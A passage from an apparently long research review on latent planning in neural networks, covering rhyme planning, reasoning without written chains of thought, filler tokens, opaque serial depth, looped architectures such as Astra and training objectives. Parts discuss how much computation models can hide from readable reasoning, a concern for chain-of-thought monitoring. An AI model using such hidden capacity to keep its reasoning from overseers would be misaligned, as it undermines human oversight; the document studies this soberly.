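Maar and colleagues also found that steering at the newline had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 2 9B. The effect was not pronounced in a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, so size does not guarantee that a model uses the newline, though it may make this more likely within a model family.

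### Why the studies disagree about small models

The papers disagree partly because they use different criteria. Maar and colleagues count it as evidence of planning if a model shifts slightly towards the right article, or if a line leads to its rhyme slightly more often than chance. Hanna and Ameisen say that a model succeeds on articles only if it usually gets "an" right, and for couplets they require the new words to suit the new rhyme better than the old words did. A 1B model could easily meet Maar and colleagues' criteria without meeting Hanna and Ameisen's.

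The prompts also differ. Maar and colleagues kept only questions that at least two of three small models could answer, and showed every model one sample answer with "a" and one with "an". Hanna and Ameisen showed one example chosen at random, which usually needed "a". The small models in Hanna and Ameisen's study therefore had less help in overriding the default "a".

Maar and colleagues' test is also better suited to detecting weak preparation than Hanna and Ameisen's. It removes both the first line and the steering, so only the words of the second line can point towards an ending. Hanna and Ameisen keep both, which gives the model strong information about the rhyme whatever the second line says. Maar and colleagues' steering is less selective, however, because it uses an average difference, which captures everything that distinguishes two sets of lines. Hanna and Ameisen's rule for finding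 rhyme features was fairly precise but missed many of them, so their steering may have been incomplete.

Rhyming ability also matters, and size predicts it poorly across model families. The instruction-tuned Gemma 3 1B rhymes slightly better than the instruction-tuned Qwen3 8B. A study limited to Qwen-3 would therefore find planned rhymes only in fairly large models, even if other kinds of planning appeared in smaller ones. All of Maar and colleagues' measures of planning rose with rhyming ability, but some no longer did when the analysis included only prompts on which a model rhymed reliably. Some of the apparent growth in planning may therefore reflect larger models rhyming more often.

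The findings are more consistent about the mechanism. In Gemma 2 9B, Maar and colleagues traced much of the steering effect to two attention heads. These heads attend to the end of the first line throughout the second line, but they usually influence the next word only near the end of the second line. The Qwen-3 models also attend back to the first line late in the second. Both findings suggest that these models prepare for a rhyme over a few words, as in "bathed in a golden light", and seldom shape a whole line around it.

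A model may also plan for a sound instead of a specific word. When Maar and colleagues tried to steer a line towards ending in "night" or "light", the share of lines with the chosen word changed by at most 20% in Gemma 2 9B and 50% in Gemma 3 27B. They tested only one first line, but the difference fits their suggestion that planning for specific words emerges later than planning for sounds. This would help explain why Haiku, which is probably much larger, had separate features for "rabbit" and "habit".

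### Answers without written reasoning

Researchers outside the companies can't inspect the largest commercial models in this way, but they can measure how hard a problem a model can solve without writing out its reasoning. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by Ward, Gould, Woodruff and colleagues, extends Ryan Greenblatt's earlier research on this question. It tested 14 models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.5 in 2026, on 43 benchmarks in areas such as mathematics, coding and general knowledge, without letting them reason in text before answering.

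For each model, Ward and colleagues fitted a curve relating its success rate to the time a person needs to answer each question. A model's time horizon is the human answer time at which the curve crosses 50%. GPT-5.5 had a horizon of about three minutes. The horizon has doubled roughly every 373 days since 2019, though the 95% confidence interval runs from 167 to 691 days. An earlier study of software tasks found a doubling time of 182 days for models using written reasoning. The two trends diverge after GPT-4, and Ward and colleagues attribute this to written reasoning, which they say produced most of the later gains.

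A second scale measures a question's difficulty by the fewest reasoning tokens that o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, needed to solve it, rather than by how long people take. GPT-5.5 could answer questions that took o3-mini about 1,500 tokens, again with 50% success. By either measure, recent models can do considerable work internally.

Recent models can also use extra token positions for computation. In Redwood Research's *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens*, Claude Opus 4.5 had to answer fairly easy competition maths problems immediately. Its accuracy rose from 45% to 51% when irrelevant text, such as a list of numbers, came before the answer. Repeating the problem had a similar effect. Earlier research found no such benefit in models released before 2024. The filler contains nothing useful, so the gain presumably comes from computation at the extra positions, like the gain Wu and colleagues'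 multiplication network got from padding zeros.

None of this proves that the models search. A question that takes a person three minutes may take a model one step if it remembers the answer or has learned a shortcut, and some of the benchmarks do test recall. The human times are also uncertain, because Claude Opus 4.7 estimated many of them. Even when a model calculates an answer, it may not look ahead. To work out how much change a customer should get, a model can add the prices and subtract the total from the payment. Each step follows from the one before, and the model doesn't need to compare alternatives or prepare for a later step.

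Model size alone also can't explain changes in the horizon, because the models were released over seven years, during which developers changed their data and training methods as well as the number of parameters. Ward and colleagues regard their estimates as a lower bound on hidden reasoning, since forcing an immediate answer may disadvantage models trained to reason in text.

### What size may stand for

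A small network can plan if its task requires planning and it can use all its capacity for that task. The Sokoban network that Taufeeque and colleagues studied has 1.29 million parameters, yet it can represent routes dozens of moves long and repair them when they fail. Qwen3-0.6B, which never wrote "an", has more than 450 times as many parameters. However, the Sokoban network reuses its weights several times before each move, so its parameter count understates how much it computes.

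A language model has to divide its parameters among grammar, facts, code and everything else it learns. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that whether it learns to plan for a task depends on the model's capacity, the task's complexity, how often the task occurs, and how much it matters to the training loss. Backward planning takes a lot of capacity because the model must learn how to prepare for each kind of goal, so a small model may gain more from improving its ordinary predictions. On this account, size matters because larger models have more spare capacity, and planning should appear first where it is simple and often useful. The results fit this prediction, since Qwen-3 models plan for articles at smaller sizes than they plan for rhymes. The explanation remains a hypothesis because the researchers did not vary how often a task appeared in training.

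Depth is another possible explanation, since larger models usually have more layers and so can perform more steps before each token, but depth alone does not explain the results. Llama-3.1-70B has more layers than Gemma-3-27B (80 versus 62) and a wider residual stream, yet only the Gemma model relies on the newline. On Xu and colleagues' star graphs, Qwen3-32B, which has 64 layers, learned to plan only two steps further than a transformer with one 20,000th of its parameters.

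No model learned to solve graphs deeper than five steps when trained only on final answers, but the strategy learned on shallower graphs worked at depths of up to eight. The number of layers therefore can't have caused the five-step limit in training. Apparently, the models found it harder to learn the strategy from right and wrong answers than to execute it.

Training data can affect planning even when size and architecture stay the same. Hanna and Ameisen compared base and instruction-tuned Qwen-3 models. The base models were slightly better at choosing between "a" and "an", a choice that is common in ordinary text. The instruction-tuned models were much better at choosing between "is" and "are", probably because instruction tuning included a lot of mathematics. The base models could also do the subtraction, but even the largest did not reliably use the result to choose the verb. Maar and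 colleagues also found that instruction tuning improves planned rhymes.

Researchers could test these explanations directly by training small language models on text with a much higher share of couplets, keeping the models' size and depth fixed. If the models began to plan whole lines around their rhymes, training data would explain the failure of today's small models more than size does. If they still improvised, lack of capacity or depth would be a better explanation.

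## How does architecture limit or help internal search?

The Sokoban DRC can represent routes dozens of moves long, while the clearest plans found in language models cover a line of verse or a few words. Architecture may explain part of the difference. To plan internally, a network needs somewhere to store the plan and enough consecutive steps of computation for one decision to build on another. Leela, the Sokoban DRC and language models differ in both respects.

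| | Leela | DRC | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a position stands for | One of 64 squares | One square of the grid | One token of the text so far |
| What a position can read | Every square | Neighbouring squares and a summary of the whole board | Itself and earlier tokens |
| Layers before each output | 15 | 9 | A fixed number, such as 62 in Gemma-3-27B |
| What the next output can draw on | The new board only | The whole hidden state | The vectors at earlier positions and the token just written |

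Leela's two-way attention lets information pass from a later move's square to an earlier move's square anywhere on the board. A language model's attention runs one way, so it must process the start of a problem without information from the end. The tree-climbing network, for example, had to build pieces of path before the goal appeared in its input.

### Counting layers

In a transformer, each layer reads what the layer below it produced. A vector at position $i$ after layer $k$ can therefore affect a later position $j$ only above layer $k$:

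$$h_i^{k} \rightarrow h_j^{l} \quad \text{only if } l > k \qquad (i<j)$$

This is true no matter how many tokens later position $j$ comes. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) explain in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* that only the chain of thought can carry information from later layers back to earlier ones.

In Gemma-3-27B, patching the newline changed the rhyme most at layer 33 of 62. If the model chooses "den" at that layer, later positions can read the choice only from layer 34 onwards, which leaves 29 layers. Suppose the model then needs ten layers to find an animal that lives in a den, ten to find something for the animal to do, and ten to fit both into the metre. Each step needs the result of the one before, so the work takes 30 layers, one more than the model has left. Waiting doesn't help, because even ten tokens later the model can read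 "den" only from layer 34 onwards.

If the model writes "The fox", however, "fox" enters the next pass at the first layer, and every layer can use it. The model no longer has to find the animal, so it has enough layers for the remaining work, which takes 20. But the written word carries far less information than the vector that produced it. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most 17 bits, and "fox" alone doesn't indicate that the line should end in "den".

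The limit applies only to steps that depend on earlier ones. The model could check "den", "pen" and "hen" separately in the same layers, given enough room in its vectors. A fixed number of layers therefore restricts how far ahead a network can work more than how many alternatives it can consider.

Leela has the same limit, with only 15 layers. The attention head that carries most of the information from the third move to the first is in layer 12, so the network has only two or three layers left to use it. The DRC has even fewer layers per move, but Taufeeque and colleagues describe a connection from its last layer back to its first. This lets the network pass a partly built route through the same layers again, both within a move and on later moves. Over ten moves, it runs through 90 layers in sequence.

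Because the DRC reuses layers, it also has to learn each operation only once. The kernel that extends a route by one square works equally well on the third square and the thirtieth. Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied such kernels by 1.4, which enabled the network to solve a 40 × 40 level even though it had trained only on 10 × 10 boards. An ordinary transformer has different weights in each layer, so the tree-climbing network had to separately learn how to retrieve a parent node in every layer that performed this step.

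### What theorists have proved

Computer scientists have studied the depth limit by comparing transformers with circuits, which are networks of simple gates. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys the results. Most concern yes-or-no questions about an input of length $n$, where $n$ grows while the number of layers stays fixed.

The main result assumes ordinary softmax attention and numerical precision that grows in proportion to $\log n$, where $n$ is the input length. Under these assumptions, a transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in TC⁰, the class solvable by constant-depth, polynomial-size circuits of AND, OR, NOT and majority gates. With a constant number of bits of precision, it is limited to a smaller class that excludes deciding whether most of the input's bits are ones. The proofs also cover two-way attention like Leela's.

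Writing intermediate tokens lifts this limit if there are enough of them. With a number of tokens proportional to $\log n$, transformers still can't solve problems outside TC⁰. With polynomially many tokens, they can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. This result assumes an idealised form of attention that averages over the highest-scoring positions.

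Most theorists believe that TC⁰ is smaller than the class of polynomial-time problems, but nobody has proved it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point to a planning problem that probably separates the two classes. The problem is to find the best actions in a Markov decision process, a model of a situation in which actions have uncertain outcomes and later choices depend on those outcomes. Under widely believed conjectures, computers can solve this problem in polynomial time but low-depth circuits can't.

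*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) supports the theory with experiments on four arithmetic problems. On the three that require many consecutive steps, transformers could represent the correct function only with a chain of thought.

These theorems have little bearing on any particular network. Leela's board always has 64 squares, so a result about growing inputs doesn't limit how well 15 layers can play chess. The theorems also concern what a network could compute with some choice of weights, not whether training would find those weights.

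How far a network can search also depends on its algorithm. A six-layer network can cover five edges if it climbs one edge per layer, but it could cover 32 if it finds neighbours in its first layer and then doubles its reach in each of the next five. Yet the 64-layer Qwen3-32B managed only five steps on star graphs, so a trained model can fall well short of the search its depth allows.

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, offer a measure for actual models. They count the longest chain of elementary operations that does not pass through readable text. For a standard transformer with $L$ layers, vectors of $d$ numbers and a text of $S$ tokens, it is roughly

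$$L\left(4\lceil \log_2 d\rceil + \lceil \log_2 S\rceil + 17\right)$$

With $d=4{,}096$ and $S=131{,}072$, each layer adds 82 operations to the depth. Doubling the number of layers doubles the depth, while doubling $d$ raises it by about 5% and doubling the text length $S$ raises it by about 1%. So a model can grow much larger without gaining much depth. Sheffield and colleagues found that depth in open models has risen slowly in recent years, and that no open chain-of-thought model exceeds 17,000 operations.

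### Repeating layers

A model that writes out its reasoning gets past the depth limit because each token starts a new pass through all the layers, but its search is then written rather than internal. The other way is to repeat layers before writing anything.

A looped transformer sends its vectors through the same block of layers several times before it produces a token. Sixty layers run twice give the same depth as 120 layers run once. The looping resembles the DRC's repeated ticks. But the DRC also passes a hidden state directly from move to move, while a looped transformer's hidden states reach later tokens only through ordinary attention.

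In COCONUT, a latent-reasoning design, the model feeds its final vector back in as the next input instead of choosing a word. Ten passes through a 30-layer model then form a hidden chain of 300 layers. A plan formed in the last layer could re-enter at the first without being reduced to one token.

Some newer language models also contain recurrent blocks, which pass a state from each token to the next. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that the longest hidden chain in a recurrent network can grow with the length of the text. Sheffield and colleagues find that the open model Kimi-K3, which uses such blocks, has much more depth per layer than standard transformers.

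How many repetitions are useful is uncertain. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, an online essay, gives these figures for looped models from 2025 and 2026:

| Model or study | Size | Repetitions |
|---|---|---|
| Huginn (2025) | 3.5 billion parameters | 32 on average in training, up to 64 in use |
| Saunshi and colleagues (2025) | 4-layer block | Up to 12 |
| Ouro (2025) | Not given | 4 |
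| Fu and colleagues (2026) | 318 million parameters | Standard design degrades between 3 and 6 and collapses at 9; a stabilised one trains with up to 12 |
| Loopie (2026) | 20 billion parameters | 2 |

The figures here are provisional because they come from an AI model's summary of the literature, and the essay's author had not read most of the papers. Designers of larger models appear to have chosen fewer repetitions. In the experiments by Saunshi and colleagues, accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of effective depth, so going from six repetitions to twelve would improve accuracy about as much as going from one to two.

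The Sokoban network also showed diminishing returns. Thinking steps, which each add nine layers of computation, raised its solve rate by 4.7%, but the benefit shrank slightly beyond 16 steps. This result is more informative about planning than higher accuracy in a looped language model, because researchers could see the decoded routes become longer and more accurate during the extra steps. Higher accuracy alone doesn't show whether a looped model's repeated layers extend a plan, recall another fact or refine a guess.

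Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model ...*, reported that OpenAI used looped layers in part of its commercial model Astra. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Sheffield and colleagues think Astra could still have two or three times the depth of OpenAI's best earlier models, some of which may have been shallower than GPT-4.

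Repeating layers does not by itself stop a looped transformer from producing a visible chain of thought, as the machine-learning writer Raschka points out. The model does more computation before each token, so it may need fewer tokens, as a larger model might. Kahn writes that a looped transformer's only natural-language output is its final answer, but the design does not require this.

A moderate increase in depth could still matter. The essay on Astra cites an estimate, from research on immediate answers by Gould, Ward and colleagues, that 30% more layers would double the length of task a model can complete without written reasoning. The estimate comes from open models that also differed in other ways, and its author has little confidence in the exact figure. He also expects repeated layers to help less than new ones.

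### Extra positions

Filler tokens, such as a row of dots between a question and its answer, give a model more positions to compute in but no more layers. If the model generates no text of its own, the longest chain of computation from question to answer is still $L$ layers long. Filler can therefore help with work the model can do in parallel, but not with a chain of steps too long for one pass.

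*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) cites tests in which Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better on common benchmarks with filler text than without it. Claude Opus 4.5 later gained six percentage points from filler in Redwood Research's test, and *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) reports similar gains in open models. On a task that requires recalling two numerical facts and adding them, 50 dots raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 21.1% to 24.1%, and counting to 50 raised Kimi K2's from 27.3% to 35.6%.

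The filler helped only when it came between the question and the answer, because one-way attention prevents positions before the question from reading it. The same restriction may explain why repeating a problem helped Opus 4.5 about as much as filler did. The model processes the opening words of the first copy without access to what follows, but each word of the second copy can draw on the entire problem, which gives the model some of the benefit of two-way attention.

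Other results show that the effect of filler depends on the task, the type of filler and the model. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), every type of filler helped Qwen3-235B to count variables, but none helped with an arithmetic task. On four-digit multiplication, where the model was already right 90.6% of the time, Fibonacci numbers added 1.5%, while lists of animals or fruits reduced accuracy almost to zero. Even the helpful fillers worked less well than written reasoning. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) found that the best filler varied between models and that smaller models gained more.

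The gains from filler in Opus and Kimi are about as large as the Sokoban network's gain from thinking steps. But thinking steps add depth, which lets the DRC extend a route it has already begun, while filler adds width. The tasks filler helps with often need little planning. For example, a model can add two remembered numbers by retrieving and combining them, without comparing possible courses of action.

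### Predicting the future board

In *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion*, Ye, Wu and colleagues (2025) changed both the architecture and the task in a chess experiment. They trained a model called DiffuSearch to produce its next move along with the boards and moves that would follow. A discrete diffusion model starts with masked tokens and fills them in over several rounds, revising uncertain ones as it goes. DiffuSearch used 20 rounds and looked four moves ahead, including the move it was about to play. Its attention ran in both directions, so its choice of first move could draw on the boards and moves it predicted would follow.

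Ye and colleagues compared it with transformers of the same basic design, with 8 layers and about 7 million parameters. One predicted the best move directly, and another scored every legal move and played the highest-scoring one. A third approach combined trained networks with Monte Carlo tree search, which explores continuations explicitly, using 100 simulations per move. The training labels came from the engine Stockfish, and the table shows results after training on 10,000 games.

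| Player | Best move chosen | Puzzles solved | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prediction | 22.1% | 4.0% | 1075 |
| Scoring every move | 31.5% | 12.7% | 1294 |
| Tree search | 27.3% | 6.9% | 1186 |
| DiffuSearch | 41.3% | 39.5% | 1728 |

The ratings come from a tournament among the programs, so they aren't comparable with human ratings. With 100,000 games, DiffuSearch reached 1995 and the best of the other three reached 1521. Stockfish itself reached 2689. Tree search was a weak opponent here, since its accuracy stopped improving after about 50 simulations. Ye and colleagues suggest that errors accumulated from the small network that scored its positions.

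DiffuSearch's advantage depended on predicting boards as well as moves. When Ye and colleagues trained it to predict only future moves, its accuracy fell to 15.1%, below that of direct prediction. An ordinary one-way transformer trained on the same sequences of moves and boards reached only 27.4%. It had to output its move before the boards that followed, so it could not use them to choose the move. The two models also generated their output differently, which may explain part of the gap.

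Another test weakens the interpretation of these results as evidence of search. Ye and colleagues replaced the strong future moves in the training data with random legal ones, but kept the first move and made each board the correct result of the move before. A model trained on this data chose the best move 39.5% of the time. It kept about 90% of the improvement over direct prediction, even though the data no longer showed how good players would continue. When the boards were random too, almost all of the improvement disappeared.

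The most likely explanation is that predicting boards teaches the model how moves change a position, which helps it judge the first move. The model may also use the predicted line to choose that move, but performance alone is not enough to tell. The model trained on 10,000 games predicted a legal move for the last step only about half the time. Researchers could test for look-ahead by overwriting a predicted board during the 20 rounds with one in which the line fails, then checking whether the model changes its first move.

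DiffuSearch is also hard to classify as either latent or written planning. Ye and colleagues call its search implicit, but the model writes its predicted boards as tokens and reads them again in the next round. Brown-Cohen and colleagues would count such intermediate tokens as readable, so if DiffuSearch does search, at least part of that search is written in readable tokens.

### Where to look for a plan

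A board makes a plan easier for researchers to find, as well as easier for the network to build. If Leela represents a rook's later arrival on h4, the obvious place to look is the vector for h4, which exists before the rook gets there. In the DRC, the same square in a particular channel stands for the same push in every level. Researchers can check such a representation against the rules of the game and the network's later moves.

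A language model has no position for a future word such as "den" until it has written everything before that word, so it has to store any plan for the word at another token's position. The plan could be on the last word of the previous line, on the newline or spread over several words, and tests on different models have pointed to different places. For a 500-token prompt, Gemma-3-27B computes 31,000 residual-stream vectors, one per token and layer, compared with 960 in Leela.

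Researchers also have to know what to look for. The third move in a chess puzzle has one starting square and one landing square, but a writer can plan a sentence's subject, tone or conclusion before choosing any of its words. A rhyme is unusually easy to test for because its sound is known in advance and it comes at the end of the line. When a probe fails to find a planned sentence, the model may have no plan, or the researchers may have looked in the wrong place or for the wrong description of it. Such a failure is therefore weaker evidence against planning than a failed search for a move in Leela.

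Text-diffusion models could make the comparison fairer. Like DiffuSearch, they work on later positions before the earlier ones are final, so researchers can look for a future word at its own position and change it. If changing a provisional rhyme also changed the words leading up to it, the experiment would closely resemble patching the third move's square in Leela.

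## How does the training objective change the pressure to plan?

A network that can represent a plan will learn to form one only if planning improves its training score and can develop through many small changes to the network's weights. Leela, the DRC and language models differ in how often planning improves the score and in how easily training can produce it.

### What each network learns to match

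Leela learns from games that the full engine plays against itself. In each position, the engine's tree search explores possible continuations. The policy network suggests which moves to explore, and the network's second output estimates who would win from each position the search reaches. Moves that look good on either count receive more visits, and the engine plays the most visited one. Training then adjusts the policy to match the visit counts, as Sandmann and colleagues explain. If the search visits move $a$ $N(a)$ times and the policy gives that move probability $p(a)$, the target and the loss are

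$$\pi(a) = \frac{N(a)}{\sum_b N(b)}, \qquad L = -\sum_a \pi(a)\log p(a)$$

If the search makes 1,000 visits from the knight-sacrifice position and 930 of them go to the knight move, the policy network should give that move a probability of 93%. It has to produce this result in a single pass through 15 layers, without access to the positions the search examined. Memorised patterns are enough in some positions, but where they fail, looking ahead internally lowers the loss.

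The DRC is trained on the rewards it earns by playing levels, not to imitate a search. A push that earns an immediate reward can lose the agent more reward later, for example by sealing a corridor. Reinforcement learning makes early pushes more or less likely depending on the rewards that follow. The agent also has to continue from the positions its own mistakes produce.

A language model learns to predict each token of an existing text:

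$$L = -\sum_t \log p(x_t \mid x_1,\ldots,x_{t-1})$$

A language model is trained with the same kind of loss as Leela, but its target is the writer's next token instead of the visit counts. Both models imitate a planner, since people plan much of what they write. However, a search over later moves produced all of Leela's targets, while many tokens, such as the "of" in "because of", need no planning.

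Language models also learn by teacher forcing, which means they predict each token from the true preceding text. If a model would have chosen a different word, training corrects its probabilities and then continues from the word in the text. Unlike the DRC, the model never has to deal with the consequences of its own choice. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) describes the resulting mismatch between training, where the earlier tokens are always correct, and use, where the model continues from its own output.

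### A task that teacher forcing fails to teach

Defenders of next-token prediction often appeal to the chain rule of probability. Any distribution over whole texts is a product of next-token probabilities, so a perfect next-token predictor would write as if it planned. Critics reply that real models make small errors, which accumulate. With a 1% chance of error per token, a 200-token answer has an 87% chance of containing at least one. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, argue that both sides overlook the possibility that, on some tasks, teacher forcing never produces an accurate next-token predictor in the first place.

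Their example is the star graph, which Xu and colleagues later used with large models. In their version, the model reads the edges in random order, then the start and the goal, and has to write the whole path, not just its first node. Suppose the graph has two branches, 7→3→9→4→1 and 7→8→2→6→5, and the goal is 5. The answer is 7, 8, 2, 6, 5, and the only choice is between 3 and 8 after the start. Working backward from the goal makes that choice easy, because 5 follows only 6, 6 follows only 2, and 2 follows only 8.

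With teacher forcing, the model can use a shortcut for every prediction except that choice. When it predicts 2, it has already received 8 as part of the correct answer, so it only needs to find the edge that begins with 8. It can find 6 and then 5 the same way. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its coach's involuntary cues.

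Once the model has learned the shortcut, it has almost no loss left on the later nodes, and only the loss on the 8 still rewards working back from the goal. That single token is hard to learn from. If any of the three backward steps is wrong, the answer is no better than a guess, so getting two of them right doesn't reduce the loss. With ten candidate operations for each step, only one combination in 1,000 would work. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue, without a formal proof, that under certain assumptions the time needed to learn such a task grows exponentially with the number of steps.

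Three models were trained on 200,000 graphs and tested on new graphs of the same shape. The table gives the results for the pretrained model, GPT-2 Large.

| Branches, nodes per path | Guessing a branch | Standard training | Teacherless training | Path written in reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 5 | 50% | 48.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 2, 20 | 50% | 49.2% | 0% | 99.9% |
| 5, 5 | 20% | 19.4% | 99.0% | 99.6% |
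| 10, 5 | 10% | 10.3% | 97.8% | 99.8% |
| 20, 5 | 5% | 3.5% | 0% | 99.9% |

Models trained the standard way did no better than guessing. A small transformer and Mamba, a recurrent design, both failed, so the problem is not specific to transformers. To check that the models had learned the shortcut, Bachmann and Nagarajan gave them a random first node and let them continue. On graphs with up to ten branches, the models nearly always followed that node's branch to its end, whether or not the goal was there.

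In teacherless training, dummy tokens replace the earlier nodes of the answer, which removes the shortcut because the model has to work out the whole path from the prompt. GPT-2 Large learned several of the graphs this way. On the one whose progress the researchers plotted, it learned the later nodes first, as expected if it works back from the goal. To work backwards, it must have most of the path in its activations before it writes the first node, which is look-ahead. But the method is unreliable, since the small transformer learned only the easiest graph and Mamba learned none.

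Writing the path in reverse worked in almost every case because the model then needs only one lookup to find each node. It solves the problem as it writes and no longer needs a latent plan.

Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that the same thing happens with stories. If a friend betrays the hero and later turns out to be a double agent, the author had the explanation in mind when writing the betrayal. A model given the betrayal can learn to predict the explanation without learning to plan it, and might then write arbitrary betrayals and explain them afterwards. They have not tested this, and they say it is unclear whether the failure extends to ordinary text.

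### How far the argument reaches

Later losses also train earlier positions, through the off-diagonal gradients behind pre-caching. But a later token can only do this while it still has some loss, and in the star graph the shortcut removes nearly all of it. Something similar may happen in verse. Few nouns fit after "The fox crept back into its", so a model can predict "den" fairly well without having chosen it in advance. Because the poet prepared for the rhyme, the words leading up to it make it easier to predict, and the model gains less from storing it early.

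A second reply is that text written by planners rewards a model for anticipating their plans, as when it predicts the "an" before "accountant". The star graph is consistent with this reply, because its first node is also a next token that depends on what comes later. A model that worked back from the goal would have a lower loss than one that guessed. Standard training therefore rewards planning on this task but does not produce it. When Bachmann and Nagarajan trained GPT-2 Large to predict only the first node, which left no shortcut to learn, it still did no better than chance.

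Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, showed that small changes make the task learnable with ordinary teacher forcing. The unmodified task defeated his eight-layer transformers even on graphs of nine nodes. They could learn small graphs if he did any of the following during training:

- hid or replaced some of the earlier nodes in the answer;
- named a random node on the correct branch as the goal, instead of always the last one;
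- mixed graphs of different sizes;
- used certain branching trees, then tested on star graphs.

The second and third changes leave the shortcut available, so the shortcut cannot be the whole cause of the failure. Frydenlund's explanation is that each change breaks the problem into smaller ones. In the example above, the model needs one backward step to reach 8 if the prompt names 2 as the goal, and two if it names 6. The model can learn the short cases first and extend them, instead of getting every step right at once.

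This also fits Saparov and colleagues' results, since their networks learned graph search from examples that required from one to twenty steps of lookahead. Ordinary text probably requires a similar range. The choice of article depends on the next noun, a set phrase on a word a little further off, and a line of verse on its last word. If so, the star graph, in which every example is equally hard, makes next-token training look worse at teaching planning than it is.

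None of Frydenlund's methods scaled well, though, and he tested at most five branches and 15 nodes per path. He also doubts that the task measures planning. In one experiment, the models had to write out the first and last node of every branch before answering. They identified both sets of nodes but could not match each first node to its last node, although following a branch involves no choice. Frydenlund concludes that tracing the branch is the hard part. Tracing it back from the goal to choose the first step is still look-ahead, even if it is not search, so the failure is relevant to latent planning.

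### Predicting several tokens at once

Gloeckle and colleagues proposed a more general remedy in 2024, which is to have the model predict several future tokens at every position. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, studied this method. One transformer feeds $k$ separate output stages, called heads, and head $m$ predicts the token $m$ places ahead:

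$$L = -\frac{1}{Tk}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{m=1}^{k}\log p_m(x_{t+m}\mid x_1,\ldots,x_t)$$

Here $T$ is the length of the text. After training, the model uses only the first head and writes one token at a time. In the star graph, the second head has to predict node 2 before the model has received node 8, so a single lookup no longer works.

On graphs with two branches of five nodes, Huang and colleagues found that next-token training stayed at 50% accuracy regardless of the amount of data. Training the model to predict one extra token raised accuracy to 100% with 500,000 examples. They then tested whether multi-token training helped only by blocking the shortcut of inferring each node from the previous one. For this they used trees in which the path branches at every step, so the previous node never determines the next. Next-token training began to work on these trees, but multi-token training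 was still better in most settings, especially with little data or a small model.

They also tested two harder puzzles. In Countdown, the solver combines given numbers to reach a target, and in 3-SAT, the solver finds true or false values that satisfy a set of logical conditions.

| Tokens predicted at each position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 60.3% | 60.4% | 63.2% | 62.1% | 64.9% |
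| 3-SAT | 10.4% | 28.2% | 69.5% | 63.1% | 87.5% |

The gain is very large on 3-SAT but small on Countdown. Accuracy alone doesn't show what the models do internally, so Huang and colleagues analysed a simplified two-layer transformer on a tiny star graph. One prompt lists the edges 3→7, 6→0, 7→2 and 3→6, then the goal 0 and the start 3, and the model has to write 6, the next node on the path from 3 to 0.

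With multi-token training, the model learned to work back from the goal in two steps. In the first layer, the last position copies the token just before it, which is the goal, 0. The position of 0 in the edge 6→0 also copies the token before it, 6. In the second layer, the last position uses the copied 0 to find the matching token among the edges and retrieves the 6 stored there.

The extra head makes the first of these steps easy to learn. It has to predict the token after next, which in this task is always the goal, and the goal always appears just before the last position. In the simplified model, this head reads directly from the first layer, so it can train that layer before the second has learned anything. With next-token training, the signal has to pass through an untrained second layer that averages over all positions. The answer, 6, never appears just before the last position, so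 the signal pushes the first layer away from copying the goal, which it needs to do.

Huang and colleagues prove this under strong assumptions, including that the two layers learn one after the other. They found similar attention patterns in an eight-layer transformer on larger graphs, though attention patterns are weaker evidence than interventions.

Here the extra head only has to copy the goal from the prompt, which it can do without a plan. This helps because copying the goal is the first step of the solution. In ordinary text, the token after next rarely indicates how a paragraph will develop, so the same training may help much less. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues also concluded that planning depends more on the task than on this change of objective.

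### Predicting a summary, or reading from both ends

A model could also learn to predict something broader than the next few tokens. Frydenlund describes a method by Yin and colleagues (2024), in which an auxiliary network compresses future tokens into a vector and the language model learns to predict that vector at special planning tokens. A much simpler method, which trained the model to predict which nodes the path contains regardless of order, did nearly as well on the star graph. The benefit may therefore come mostly from having to predict the later nodes, rather than from compressing them into a vector.

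Frydenlund's own version keeps some information about order. It trains the model to score nodes on the path higher than nodes on other branches, and to score nearer nodes on the path higher than more distant ones. In his tests, this worked better than predicting an unordered set, though it too failed on larger graphs.

Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a model with two encoders, one that reads forward and one that reads backward. This could help for the same reason that reversing the path does, since the path through a star graph is easy to find from the goal. However, Frydenlund warns that success on star graphs is a poor guide to how well a new method teaches planning, because so many minor changes make the graphs learnable. The methods would need to be tested on text, for example by measuring whether they make a model of fixed size more likely to plan a line around its rhyme.

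### What instruction tuning changes

Companies usually train a language model further after it has learned to predict text. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, by Nainani and colleagues, compares the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B to examine how this further training affects planning.

The method looks for features that promote a token the model has not yet written, suppresses them at an earlier position, and lets the model continue. A feature counts as planning if suppressing it changes the next token, changes at least one token on the way to the later one, and removes the later token from the output. It counts as improvisation if it affects the later token only immediately before the model writes it.

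For the carrot couplet, the instruction-tuned model wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit" and showed no planning. Features for "habit" mattered only at the last word, which agrees with what Jacopin found in the base model.

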